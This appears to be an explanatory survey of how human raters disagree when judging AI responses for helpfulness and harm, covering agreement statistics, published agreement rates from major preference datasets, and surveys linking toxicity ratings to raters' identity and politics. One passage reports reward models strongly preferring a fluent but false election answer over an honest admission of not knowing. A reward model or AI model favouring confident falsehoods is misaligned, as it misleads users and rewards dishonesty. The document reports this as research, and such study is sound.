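# Rater disagreement about harmful and helpful AI responses, and how labels combine it

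## What raters are asked, and how their disagreement is measured

Companies that build AI assistants pay people, called raters, to judge what the assistants write. A rater reads a request and one or more responses to it, then records which response is better or whether a response is harmful. Each thing a rater judges is called an item, which can be a comment, a request, a conversation, an image or a pair of responses. Developers use the judgments to train and test the assistant and the filters around it. Two raters often judge the same item differently, but training and testing usually require one answer per item, so developers have to decide how to handle the disagreement.

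### The two tasks

In a preference comparison, the rater sees two responses to the same request and picks the better one. Some projects instead ask raters to score each response from 1 to 5, and infer the preference from the difference between the scores. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) collects real cases in which raters disagreed. In one, the user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response is 356 words on factors to consider, and the other is 53 words explaining that it depends on personal preference.

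Raters judge harm one item at a time. For example, a rater might mark an internet comment that contains a slur as toxic or not toxic, or place it on a scale. *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error* (2023) models the rater as noticing the comment's features, assigning each an amount of toxicity, and reporting the total as a label or a score. Under this model, two raters who notice the same features can still disagree because they weight them differently.

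Developers usually use preference comparisons to train an assistant through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks the process into four steps. Raters rank possible outputs. If several raters ranked the same output, the developer combines their rankings. The combined rankings train a reward model, which can then score any response, including ones no rater has seen. Finally, the developer adjusts the assistant to produce responses with higher scores. The reward model is trained on pairs of responses to score the chosen one above the rejected one, usually with a formula called the Bradley-Terry model. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the assistant directly on the same comparisons.

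Harm ratings can also train a reward model, or a safety classifier, which sorts requests or responses into safe and unsafe so that a developer can block the unsafe ones. Both kinds of label are also used to test classifiers and AI judges (systems that grade other systems' responses), whose outputs count as correct when they match the human label. Suppose two of three raters prefer the short necklace answer. Under a majority vote, the reward model is trained to score the short answer higher, and a test based on the same label counts any judge that picks the long one as wrong.

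### Four causes of disagreement

The simplest cause of disagreement is rater error. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) uses the term only when the rater did not follow the instructions. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) lists sloppy work, misunderstood instructions and faulty interfaces as typical sources. Training, feedback and clearer forms reduce these errors.

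An item can also be ambiguous. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of a text with a reclaimed slur. Whether it is hate speech depends on who wrote it, which the rater may have no way of knowing. Requests to assistants can be ambiguous too. In Zhang and colleagues' data, one user asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server (a database program). One response was a first-person description of a robust, scalable server, and the other was a command prompt ready for input. Both are fair readings of the request. More context would settle many such cases, and a better rule would settle many where the gap is in the instructions rather than the item.

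Raters who understand the item perfectly may still hold different standards. When a user asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, one response rejected the idea and another listed some ways, and raters disagreed about which was better. Raters may also interpret the question differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. They treat this as a fault in the question, since each rater is answering a different one. The distinction matters to developers because rewording the instructions can get raters to read "helpful" the same way, but it won't make them agree about physically disciplining pets.

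The last cause is that a rater may have no settled opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues take this idea from survey research. In 1964, Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political question at different times were only weakly correlated. Many respondents seem to have had no view and to have answered to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. In a milder form of the problem, people form a preference on the spot from whatever strikes them at that moment. They may choose A over B in a direct comparison and then give B the higher score, although the field treats comparisons and scores as measures of the same thing. Applying these survey findings to ratings of AI responses is partly an analogy. Ghafouri and colleagues grant that choosing between two concrete responses can be easier than answering a question about policy, and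 that raters probably do have stable preferences where one response is clearly better. They worry mostly about value-laden judgments, which are common in harm ratings.

Zhang and colleagues sorted disagreements from two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, by cause. Preferences about response length contributed to 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, underspecified requests to 20% and 22%, and errors in the responses, such as invented facts, to 14% and 24%. One rater may miss such an error while another notices and forgives it, so the last two figures don't measure rater mistakes alone. The samples were small (100 disagreements per dataset to develop the categories, then 50 more to check them), and one disagreement can have several causes. The categories also leave out raters who had no opinion, because reading the item can't reveal that. For harm ratings,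 the nearest evidence is a study of offensive language by Sandri and colleagues. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) reports that the study sorted disagreements into sloppiness, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity, and found subjectivity the most common.

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) divides rater disagreement into noise, which comes from mistakes and unclear methods and which developers should remove, and signal, which comes from the nature of the task and which developers should record. The distinction is useful, but developers can't tell from a split vote alone which kind of disagreement it reflects.

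### Percent agreement, kappa and alpha

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. It is easy to understand but hard to compare across studies, because the amount of agreement expected by chance varies. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) gives the example of two people who label at random. On average, they agree on half the items if there are two labels and on a third if there are three.

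Chance-corrected statistics subtract this. The best known is kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is the raters' agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. It is 1 when raters always agree, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

If raters comparing two responses agree 63% of the time, and the first and second responses each get half of the votes, then chance agreement is 50%, because two raters choosing at random would both pick the first response in 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of cases and both pick the second in another 25%. Kappa is then (0.63 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.26, which means the raters' agreement is about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

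The versions of kappa differ in how they estimate chance agreement. Cohen's kappa compares two raters and bases the estimate on how often each of them uses each label. In an example from Artstein and Poesio, two raters choose between two labels and agree on 70 of 100 items; one gives the first label to 30 items and the other to 40. Chance agreement is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54, and kappa is about 0.35. Fleiss' kappa estimates chance agreement from all the raters' labels pooled together. It handles more than two raters by counting pairs, so if three raters split two to one on an item, one pair out of three agrees. The two versions often give similar values, but they are different statistics, and Artstein (2017), in *Inter-annotator Agreement*, asks researchers who report a "kappa" to specify which one they mean.

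Krippendorff's alpha is instead based on disagreement, and equals 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which two observers label ten items 0 or 1 and agree on six. Because 0 is the more common label, chance would produce nearly that much agreement, so alpha is only 0.095. Alpha can be calculated for any number of raters and with missing ratings, which suits datasets where each rater sees only some of the items. It can also weight disagreements by size. On a 100-point harm scale, 60 against 65 is a smaller disagreement than 60 against 5, but unweighted kappa counts them the same. One set of ratings in Krippendorff's paper has an alpha of 0.743 if every mismatch counts equally and 0.849 if larger gaps count for more.

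Harm ratings raise a further difficulty because "unsafe" is often a rare label. If two raters each mark 95% of responses safe, they would agree on 90.5% of responses by chance alone (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05). The table shows three ways two raters can agree on 90 out of 100 responses. The first two rows come from *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014), with "yes" and "no" changed to "safe" and "unsafe". The third row adds a balanced case for comparison.

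| Both say safe | Raters differ | Both say unsafe | Percent agreement | Chance agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 0 | 90% | 90.5% | −0.05 |
| 85 | 10 | 5 | 90% | 82% | 0.44 |
| 45 | 10 | 45 | 90% | 50% | 0.80 |

Some statisticians regard the low values as a defect of kappa. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, had three evaluators classify 57 clinical trials, nearly all of which had randomized individuals rather than communities. The evaluators agreed 84% of the time on which of the two a trial had randomized, but kappa was 0.04. Zec and colleagues recommend a statistic called AC1, which makes a lower estimate of chance agreement and gave 0.88. AC1 seems a poor fit for safety labels, because the purpose of labeling is to find unsafe responses and AC1 can be high even when raters agree on none of them. In the first row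 of the table it is 0.89, yet the two raters have not agreed on a single unsafe response. A low kappa with a rare label is still weak evidence that raters are careless, since it depends on a few items. The confidence interval around the 0.04 ran from −1 to 1. A simpler remedy, which Shankar and Bangdiwala trace to Cicchetti and Feinstein, is to report agreement separately for each label. In the second row each rater flags ten responses and five of them are the same, so when one rater labels a response unsafe, the other agrees half the time.

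Artstein describes a convention in computational linguistics of accepting agreement coefficients above 0.8 as reliable, and somewhat lower ones in some circumstances. Judgments about AI responses rarely reach that level. Even when three members of Zhang's team independently sorted the same examples of disagreement by cause, their Cohen's kappa was only 0.59 for one dataset and 0.58 for the other. Artstein and Poesio note that high agreement would not prove the labels right, since raters can share a prejudice. Coyne makes the more basic objection that agreement tests a set of labels only if there is some standard on which raters ought to converge. If a developer recruited raters to represent the range of views in a population, low agreement may accurately reflect that range.

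### What a single agreement rate hides

An overall coefficient can hide large differences in agreement between types of items. Artstein describes a project in which four raters scored the coherence of a computer character's replies from 1 to 5. Alpha was 0.786 overall and 0.794 for replies that addressed the question. For evasive replies, which made up about half the data, it was 0.097, barely above chance. The raters could tell that evasive replies were generally less coherent than the others, but could not rank the evasive replies against each other.

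The 63% from the earlier example has the same weakness. Suppose every pair of responses divides raters about 75 to 25. Two raters drawn at random both choose the majority's response with probability 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625 and both choose the minority's with probability 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625, so they agree 62.5% of the time, or 63% after rounding. Now suppose raters are unanimous on 26% of pairs and their votes on the other 74% are coin flips. They agree on all of the unanimous pairs and half of the rest, which gives 0.26 + 0.37 = 0.63. If raters choose the first and second responses equally often overall, kappa is about 0.26 in both cases.

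These datasets are very different to learn from. When every pair splits 75 to 25, most people prefer one response in each pair, and collecting more votes will identify it. When 74% of pairs are coin flips, the majority labels on those pairs are due to chance, however many votes are collected.

Two ratings per pair cannot tell the datasets apart. Neither, less obviously, can three. If a share *p* of raters prefers the first response, two votes match with probability 1 − 2*p*(1 − *p*) and three votes are unanimous with probability 1 − 3*p*(1 − *p*). Both depend on the same quantity, so once the agreement rate between two raters is known, a third vote adds nothing on this point. The difference appears at four ratings and becomes plain at ten, assuming that raters vote independently:

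| Ratings per pair | Unanimous, if every pair splits about 75 to 25 | Unanimous, if 26% are settled and 74% are coin flips |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63% | 63% |
| 3 | 44.5% | 44.5% |
| 4 | 33% | 35% |
| 10 | 6% | 26% |

One rating from each of ten people can't show whether raters disagree with each other or are each unsure. A 75 to 25 split appears if three quarters of raters firmly prefer one response, but also if every rater wavers and picks that response three times out of four. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a wavering rater may have a weak but real preference worth training on. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher has to show the same raters the same item again. Repetition won't reveal that a rater always takes "helpful" to mean "informative", because that rater will still give consistent answers. To detect this, researchers have to ask raters what they took the word to mean, or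 look for items on which groups of raters consistently diverge.

### Four ways to combine the votes

A majority vote keeps only the label that most raters chose. In adjudication, the raters settle the disagreement by discussion, or a designated person, often a specialist, decides. Reliability weighting uses a statistical model, such as Dawid and Skene's classic one, to estimate how accurate each rater is, and gives more weight to the votes of accurate raters. The remaining option is to train on the label distribution, which is the share of raters who chose each label. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) goes further and trains a model to predict each rater's label separately.

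Majority voting is standard practice for reward models, according to Zhang and colleagues. Xu and colleagues report that some major preference datasets have only one rater per item, so there are no labels to combine and any disagreement can't be observed.

According to Coyne, the appropriate method depends on the raters' role. If they stand in for the designers and apply the designers' standards to new cases, disagreement is noise and a single winning label loses little. A single label is also defensible if they are witnesses to an objective fact, because a majority of fairly accurate witnesses is usually right. If they are evidence of what a community finds offensive, the developer wants to know how they split, and a majority vote discards that information. In the last case, raters have some authority of their own as a representative sample of the public. Majority rule then has a political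 justification, since people who lose one vote can still win others, though that argument is weaker for a minority that loses on the same kind of item every time.

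## Agreement rates in published preference datasets

Developers began publishing agreement rates when they started training language models on preference comparisons. Researchers still compare new rates with the best-known ones, which date from 2020 to 2023 and concern models that have since been replaced. *TaP* (2025), which describes a method of generating preference data automatically, reports that human raters agreed nearly 80% of the time on responses to 300 prompts, and presents this as better than the 60% to 75% reported elsewhere. Whether it is better depends on what each project counted as agreement.

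### OpenAI's summaries and instructions

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), raters picked the best of four summaries of a Reddit post. They agreed with the authors 38% ± 5% of the time. Random choice would give 25%, so the chance-corrected agreement is only about 0.17. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) report in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that the raters liked the resulting model's summaries, but the researchers thought them fairly poor.

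Stiennon and colleagues worked to bring their raters' judgments closer to their own. During paid training, raters sometimes learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers then gave regular feedback, answered questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the weakest performers. Raters compared two summaries at a time, using a nine-point scale to show how confident they were that one was better. When the researchers calculated agreement, they ignored how confident each person was and left out any comparison in which either person had no preference.

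On pairs of summaries from a single model, raters agreed with researchers 77% ± 2% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% ± 4% of the time. These margins are one standard error, so the 95% intervals are roughly 73% to 81% and 65% to 81%. The data therefore don't show that raters matched the researchers better than the researchers matched each other. About 440 independent comparisons would produce a standard error of 2 points, and about 120 would produce one of 4 points.

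Agreement also varied within the project, from about 65% for the least proficient raters on the hardest pairs (two summaries from the same trained model) to about 85% for the most proficient raters on the easiest pairs. Researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest pairs and 80% of the easiest, and on about 95% when they had discussed the comparisons. Across the training data, raters agreed with each other 72% of the time. Most training comparisons had only one rater, but 10% to 20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool, which let the researchers check agreement.

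OpenAI extended the method from summaries to general requests with InstructGPT, an early assistant. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. The contractors ranked four to nine responses to each request. A ranking of four responses gives six pairs and a ranking of nine gives 36, all reflecting one person's view. The raters who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% ± 1.5% of the time, and a second group who produced no training data agreed 77.3% ± 1.3% of the time.

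The error bars in this paper are 95% intervals, so the gap between the groups is probably not due to sampling error. The gap is surprising because only the first group had passed a screening test. The two groups may have judged different responses, but in any case the figures do not support the idea that screening raised agreement. Ouyang and colleagues also compare their rates with the 73% ± 4% for the summarization researchers. That margin is a standard error, so the comparison makes the older figure look more precise than it was.

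Ouyang and colleagues call their agreement rates "quite high" when they describe their methods. Later, when they discuss whose preferences the model has learned, they say that raters disagree on many examples. Both descriptions are fair, because at 73% agreement, two raters give opposite answers on more than a quarter of pairs. Most comparisons had only one rater, so the training data can't show which pairs those are.

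### Anthropic's helpful and harmless data

Anthropic reported a lower agreement rate the same year. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), raters chatted with a model and chose between two responses at each turn. In one version of the task, they asked for help and chose the more helpful response. In the other, called red-teaming, they tried to provoke bad behavior and chose the more harmful response. Each comparison reflects only the judgment of the rater who held the conversation.

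Anthropic let raters decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. It selected raters for the quality of their writing and conversation and did not filter them by agreement. The interface recorded how strong each preference was, and the dataset leaves out ties and preferences at the weakest setting.

Bai and colleagues report that researchers and raters agreed on about 63% of roughly 320 comparisons, which they call poor agreement. They suspect the sample was unrepresentative, because their reward model was also several points less accurate on it than on the full test set. The 95% margin of error for a sample of that size is about 5 points either way. The 63% combines helpfulness and harm comparisons, and the data the sample came from had about twice as many helpfulness comparisons as harm comparisons.

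*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), a companion project, measured agreement about harm. Three reviewers each read 1,000 red-team conversations and rated how far the attacker had succeeded in making the assistant "say something bad". The attackers had already rated their own success on the same five-point scale. Fleiss' kappa for the three reviewers and the attacker was 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker. Part of the original disagreement therefore came from the scale, but the paper still describes the agreement as "poor to fair". The reviewers' ratings were a follow-up check, and the attackers alone made the comparisons that trained Anthropic's harmlessness model.

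### Llama 2 and AlpacaFarm

Meta collected over 1.4 million comparisons for *Llama 2* (2023), a family of openly released models. Raters had to choose one response, but could mark it as only "negligibly better" or say they were unsure. The published agreement figures are from a different set of judgments, in which three raters assessed each item to test the finished models.

For helpfulness, raters compared models on about 4,000 prompts using a seven-point scale. Gwet's AC2, a version of AC1 that counts near misses as partial agreement, ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 and was lowest when the two models were about equally good. For safety, raters scored responses to about 2,000 adversarial prompts on a five-point scale, and AC2 ranged from 0.70 to 0.95. It averaged 0.92 for Llama 2's own responses and was lower in batches where more responses broke the safety rules. The safety values are high partly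 because violations were rare, and AC1 and AC2 tend to be high when most responses get the same label.

Meta also removed one kind of disagreement from its safety training data by excluding every comparison in which a rater preferred an unsafe response to a safe one. It reasoned that people would prefer the safer response.

*AlpacaFarm* (2023) describes a simulator for testing training methods without paying human raters. To check how closely it imitated people, its developers recruited 34 raters and kept the 16 who agreed with the developers more than 70% of the time. These raters had to choose between two responses and could not call a tie. A rater matched the majority vote of three others 66% of the time. Labeling 10,000 training pairs cost $3,000, at $300 per thousand judgments, which implies that one rater labeled each pair.

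### Why the rates do not form a ranking

| Source | Who was compared | Judgment | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Raters with researchers | Two summaries, indifferent votes left out | 77% ± 2% (standard error) |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Researchers with each other | Same | 73% ± 4% (standard error) |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Training raters with each other | Rankings of four to nine responses | 72.6% ± 1.5% (95% interval) |
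| Ouyang and colleagues | Held-out raters with each other | Rankings of responses | 77.3% ± 1.3% (95% interval) |
| Bai and colleagues | Researchers with raters | Two responses, no ties, weakest preferences left out | About 63% |
| *AlpacaFarm* | One rater with the majority of three others | Two responses, no ties | 66% |
| *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* | Attacker and three reviewers | Attack success from 0 to 4 | Fleiss' kappa 0.32 |
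| *Llama 2*, helpfulness | Three raters | Seven-point scale | AC2 0.37 to 0.55 |
| *Llama 2*, safety | Three raters | Five-point scale | AC1/AC2 0.70 to 0.95 |

These percentages measure different things, so they can't be compared directly. For example, a rater is more likely to match a majority of three than a single person. If raters split 75 to 25 on every pair of responses, two raters agree 62.5% of the time, as calculated earlier. A majority of three picks the more popular response 84% of the time, so a fourth rater matches it with probability 0.75 × 0.84 + 0.25 × 0.16, or 67%. AlpacaFarm's 66% could therefore come from raters who agree with each other no more often than Anthropic's researchers and raters did.

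Leaving out indifferent votes also raises agreement. If a fifth of pairs were so close that a forced choice on them would be a coin flip, and agreement on the rest were 77%, the rate for all pairs would be about 72%. Stiennon and colleagues didn't need to correct for this, because they were checking whether raters shared their standards where both had a view, but anyone comparing their 77% with AlpacaFarm's forced choices needs to.

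The choice of pairs probably affects agreement most. The 20-point range within Stiennon and colleagues' project is wider than the gap between the lowest and highest percentages in the table. Meta found that raters agreed more often when two responses were clearly different. Its reward model for helpfulness followed the same pattern, predicting the rater's choice 81% of the time for pairs marked "significantly better" and 55% of the time for pairs marked "negligibly better" or unsure. Agreement also varies with the type of request. *HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, has four votes for each pair, and agreement between each rater and the others ranged from about 60% to 74% across 11 categories of request.

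A developer can also raise agreement by selecting or training raters to apply its own standards. *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset about the safety of question-and-answer pairs, used 70 full-time raters and required 90% agreement in checks on each batch. Over two months, agreement in those checks rose from 60–70% to 88–92%. Clearer criteria for harm accounted for an increase of about 15%. The rise is good evidence that raters learned the developer's definition of harm, but little evidence of whether people outside the project would accept it.

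### Rechecking old labels

Researchers can recheck a comparison by asking for the judgment in another form, such as a separate score for each response, but a mismatch doesn't show which judgment is wrong. A later revision of *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites a 2024 finding by Bansal and colleagues that preferences inferred from scores and from rankings differ significantly, for both human and AI raters. A rater who reverses an earlier label when the format changes may therefore be reacting to the format.

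Another way to measure agreement is to compare raters' labels with reward model scores. In a 2024 check of Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, over 25% of the dataset had low or no agreement with a committee of reward models. The labels might be wrong in those cases, but the models might be wrong instead, or the rater might hold a minority view.

Anthropic's original paper contains evidence for both possibilities. The company's largest reward model was trained only on raters' choices, yet it agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the raters did, plausibly because training on many people's choices averages out individual quirks. If so, when the model disagrees with a label, the rater may only have made an unusual choice, which is not an error on a pair like the gold and silver necklace responses.

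The same reward models could also be confidently wrong. In one test, researchers wrote two answers to a question about how US presidential elections work. One was an honest admission of not knowing, which they labeled as better. The other was fluent and detailed but gave false information, including the wrong number of electors. The reward models strongly preferred the false answer. The three worst mistakes in that test all followed this pattern. A committee of similar models would flag the researchers' labels as suspect in these cases.

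Adding models to the committee helps only if they make different mistakes. *TaP* reports that AI raters agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, while humans agreed with each other nearly 80% of the time. The AI raters also agreed closely with humans, reaching 90% in some cases, and the paper treats this as evidence that they reliably reflect human preferences. They may do so on average, but models can also agree with each other because they learned similar habits. A committee's verdict is therefore a good reason to show a comparison to more people, but only weak grounds for reversing the label.

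### Datasets that keep individual votes

Newer datasets make some of this checking possible because they include individual votes. Zhang and colleagues could sort disagreements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 by cause only because both datasets had several judgments per item. Both also drew on more people than the early projects. Zhang and colleagues count 189 raters in MultiPref, averaging 225 examples each (roughly 42,500 judgments), and about 1,000 in HelpSteer2, averaging 75 each (roughly 75,000). At one stage of Anthropic's project, about 20 people had produced some 80% of the data.

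If 20 people supply most of the labels, the agreement rate describes those 20, and one prolific rater with unusual tastes can shift it. With 1,000 raters, no individual affects the rate much, but with only 75 examples from each person, it is harder for a researcher to separate that person's standards from chance. Neither dataset's raters represent the public, since both required fluent English and HelpSteer2 accepted only raters based in the United States.

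### Harm compared with helpfulness

Harm seems more contested than helpfulness, so raters might agree about it less. InstructGPT's history gives this some support. Ouyang and colleagues first asked raters whether a response was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how someone would use the response. They replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether the response contained violent content. The low kappas for Anthropic's red-team conversations are also consistent with this, but the reviewers did no comparable task on helpfulness.

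In projects that measured agreement on both helpfulness and harm, it was usually higher for harm. *RMB* (2024), a test set for reward models, reports 70% agreement on which response was more helpful and 86% on which was more harmless. For both tasks, students picked the considerations that mattered most for the request, then chose between two responses. If the order of responses was random, chance agreement was 50% for both tasks, so the chance-corrected values are about 0.40 and 0.72. Rare labels can't explain that gap, but the harmlessness pairs may have been easier to judge, since it is easy to pick the more harmless response when one is a refusal and the other gives dangerous instructions.

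*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports ratings from two people who judged the same responses for both harm and helpfulness. On 720 English responses, they disagreed about harm in 32 cases (4.4%) and about helpfulness in 69 (9.6%). Across six models in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, Cohen's kappa was higher for harm in 13 of the 18 model-language combinations, higher for helpfulness in four and equal in one. This is close to a like-for-like comparison, but it rests on two people and on single ratings. The requests were also attempts to elicit harm, and it is less clear what counts as a helpful answer to such a request than to an ordinary question.

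These results don't show whether raters agree more about harm or about helpfulness in the comparisons that developers use in training. Llama 2's safety figures are higher than its helpfulness figures, but the prompts, scales and frequency of the labels all differed. Anthropic's 63% combines the two tasks. None of these projects had the same raters compare the same pairs for both helpfulness and harm, which a proper test would require. Such a test would also need to include ordinary requests as well as hostile ones.

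Agreement rates in recent harm studies also depend on how the study is designed. For *RedVox* (2026), a safety test of speech models, two native speakers of each of five languages labeled 250 responses in all as safe, controversial or unsafe. Agreement (AC1) was 0.65 with three categories and 0.78 after the researchers merged "controversial" with "unsafe". In French, it rose from 0.66 to 0.96, so nearly all of the French raters' disagreement was about whether a response was controversial or unsafe.

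Agreement also varies with the model being rated. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), 17 people rated responses from four models on a five-point harm scale. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.799 overall, but ranged from 0.534 for Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 0.818 for GPT-4o. Raters most often disagreed about whether a response was a complete refusal or a harmless but engaged reply, the two lowest points on the scale, so in these cases they mostly agreed that the response was harmless.

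## Surveys linking toxicity and harm ratings to identity and politics

An overall agreement rate doesn't show who disagrees with whom. If disagreements follow race, age or politics, the labels depend on whom the developer recruited, but if they are unrelated to raters' backgrounds, a developer can hire almost anyone and get similar labels on average. To find out, researchers have asked raters about their backgrounds and opinions and compared the answers with their ratings. Four of the five large surveys described here cover online comments, and the fifth covers conversations with chatbots.

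Differences in ratings between demographic groups are hard to interpret because the groups also differ in their opinions. Suppose Black raters find a post more offensive than white raters do. The reason may be a view about racism that is more common among Black raters. If so, white raters who hold that view would give the post the same score, and a developer who wanted that perspective would need to ask raters about their views rather than their race. Researchers can test this explanation only if they measure both attitudes and demographics and analyze them together.

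### Racial attitudes and political leaning

For *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues recruited 641 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and had them all rate the same 15 posts. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people. Five were in African American English, a group of dialects common among Black Americans, and contained neither prejudice nor swearing. The other five contained vulgar words that did not refer to any group. Raters scored how offensive and how racist each post was, then answered questions about their politics and seven attitudes. Some questions came from the Modern Racism Scale, on which people score higher if they deny that minorities face discrimination or resent minorities' demands. Sap and colleagues call this score "racist beliefs".

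Racist beliefs predicted ratings of the anti-Black posts better than any other trait in the survey. The middle column of the table gives the correlation between each trait and how offensive raters found those posts, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. Sap and colleagues tested each trait separately, but they also published the correlations between traits. The last column uses these to estimate each trait's correlation with the ratings when racist beliefs are held constant. The figures for gender and race were converted from differences between group averages.

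| Trait | Correlation with offensiveness of anti-Black posts | Estimate with racist beliefs held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | n/a |
| Belief that hate speech harms minorities | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| Support for unrestricted offensive speech | −0.39 | −0.14 |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | −0.02 |
| Woman rather than man | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Black rather than white | 0.10 | About 0 |

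Conservatives found the anti-Black posts less offensive than liberals did, but this difference nearly disappears among raters with the same score for racist beliefs. The small difference between Black and white raters, whose average ratings were 3.85 and 3.59 out of 5, also nearly disappears. Raters with more racist beliefs still found the posts less offensive when politics was held constant (a correlation of about −0.38).

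These estimates suggest that attitudes account for much of what looks like an effect of politics or race. However, the attitude questions overlap with the posts. The scale includes the statement that discrimination against minorities is no longer a problem, and the posts include the claim that anti-Black racism isn't a big deal. Someone who agrees with the statement will probably not find the post offensive, so part of the correlation comes from measuring the same opinion twice.

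Conservative raters rated the vulgar posts as more offensive than liberals did (a correlation of 0.17), so they were not more lenient in general. Valuing tradition correlated more strongly with rating these posts as offensive (0.25). For posts in African American English, conservatism correlated only weakly with ratings of racism (0.08), and the correlation fell just short of statistical significance.

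Sap and colleagues got clearer results from a larger set of 571 posts, taken from existing toxicity datasets. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black raters rated each post. Conservatives rated the posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist than liberals did. The rater's race made no detectable difference to ratings of the African American English posts in either the set of 15 or the set of 571. A developer who replaced liberal raters with conservative ones would therefore tend to get fewer "toxic" labels on anti-Black posts and more on swearing, and the overall rate might hardly change.

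### Demographics with politics held constant

Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, estimated how raters' judgments were associated with many traits at once. They had 17,280 American raters judge 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and the message board 4chan, with five raters per comment. They deliberately included many comments of the kind that had divided raters in a pilot study, and all five raters gave the same score on only 15% of the final set.

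Their model estimates how the odds of calling a random comment at least moderately toxic change with one trait while the others stay the same. An odds ratio of 1 means no change. For scale, the last column of the table uses a hypothetical comparison group that calls 30% of comments toxic.

| Trait | Comparison group | Odds ratio | Share of comments called toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion very important | Religion not important | 1.84 | 44% |
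| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 1.64 | 41% |
| Has been a target of toxic content | Has not | 1.48 | 39% |
| Parent | Not a parent | 1.33 | 36% |
| Aged 18 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.24 | 35% |
| Racial or ethnic minority | Non-minority | 1.13 | 33% |
| Conservative | Liberal | 1.02 (not significant) | About 30% |
| Female | Male | 0.95 (not significant) | 29% |
| Has witnessed toxic content | Has not | 0.78 | 25% |

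The near-zero difference between conservatives and liberals may not contradict Sap and colleagues, because the two surveys covered different things. Kumar and colleagues averaged over comments of every kind, so a tendency to flag more swearing could cancel a tendency to flag fewer racist comments. Their model also holds religion constant. Religious raters were stricter, and religious Americans are more often conservative, so some of what would otherwise look like a political difference may appear as a religious one.

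In the model, personal experience of harassment does not fully explain why LGBTQ+ raters were stricter. LGBTQ+ people report more online harassment than others, and people who had been targets were more likely to call comments toxic. But the odds ratio of 1.64 controls for that experience, at least as far as a yes-or-no question can measure it. Kumar and colleagues did not measure racial attitudes, so the small difference between minority and non-minority raters could come from the views that Sap and colleagues studied.

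### Raters recruited by identity

Some researchers argue that developers should hire raters from the groups that comments mention, because those raters may notice insults that others miss. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) tested whether this would change the labels. They formed three pools of Americans aged 18 to 35: African American raters, LGBTQ raters, and a control pool of people who identified as neither. Five members of each pool rated each of 25,500 comments from news sites, for a total of 382,500 ratings. A third of the comments mentioned African Americans, a third LGBTQ people, and a third neither group.

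The pools differed very little, on average, in how they rated toxicity. LGBTQ raters had about 4% higher odds of calling a comment toxic than the control pool, and African American raters did not differ significantly from it. The gaps were wider for threats, with odds 22% higher for LGBTQ raters and 40% higher for African American raters. African American raters were slightly less likely than the control pool to call a comment insulting.

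Most of these differences are statistically significant, but with 382,500 ratings, even tiny differences would be. The ratings also came from only a few hundred people, each of whom judged many comments. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) found in simulations that statistical tests substantially underestimate p-values if they ignore repeated ratings from the same person. Goyal and colleagues included each rater's ID as a covariate in their model, which may not fully correct for this problem.

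The 4% for LGBTQ raters is far below the 64% that Kumar and colleagues found. Screening may explain part of the gap. The company that recruited raters for Goyal and colleagues gave candidates 50 practice questions, explained the answer whenever they got one wrong, and kept the most accurate candidates. Kumar and colleagues let raters apply their own idea of toxicity. Teaching everyone the same definition should bring the pools' ratings closer together, though neither team tested this.

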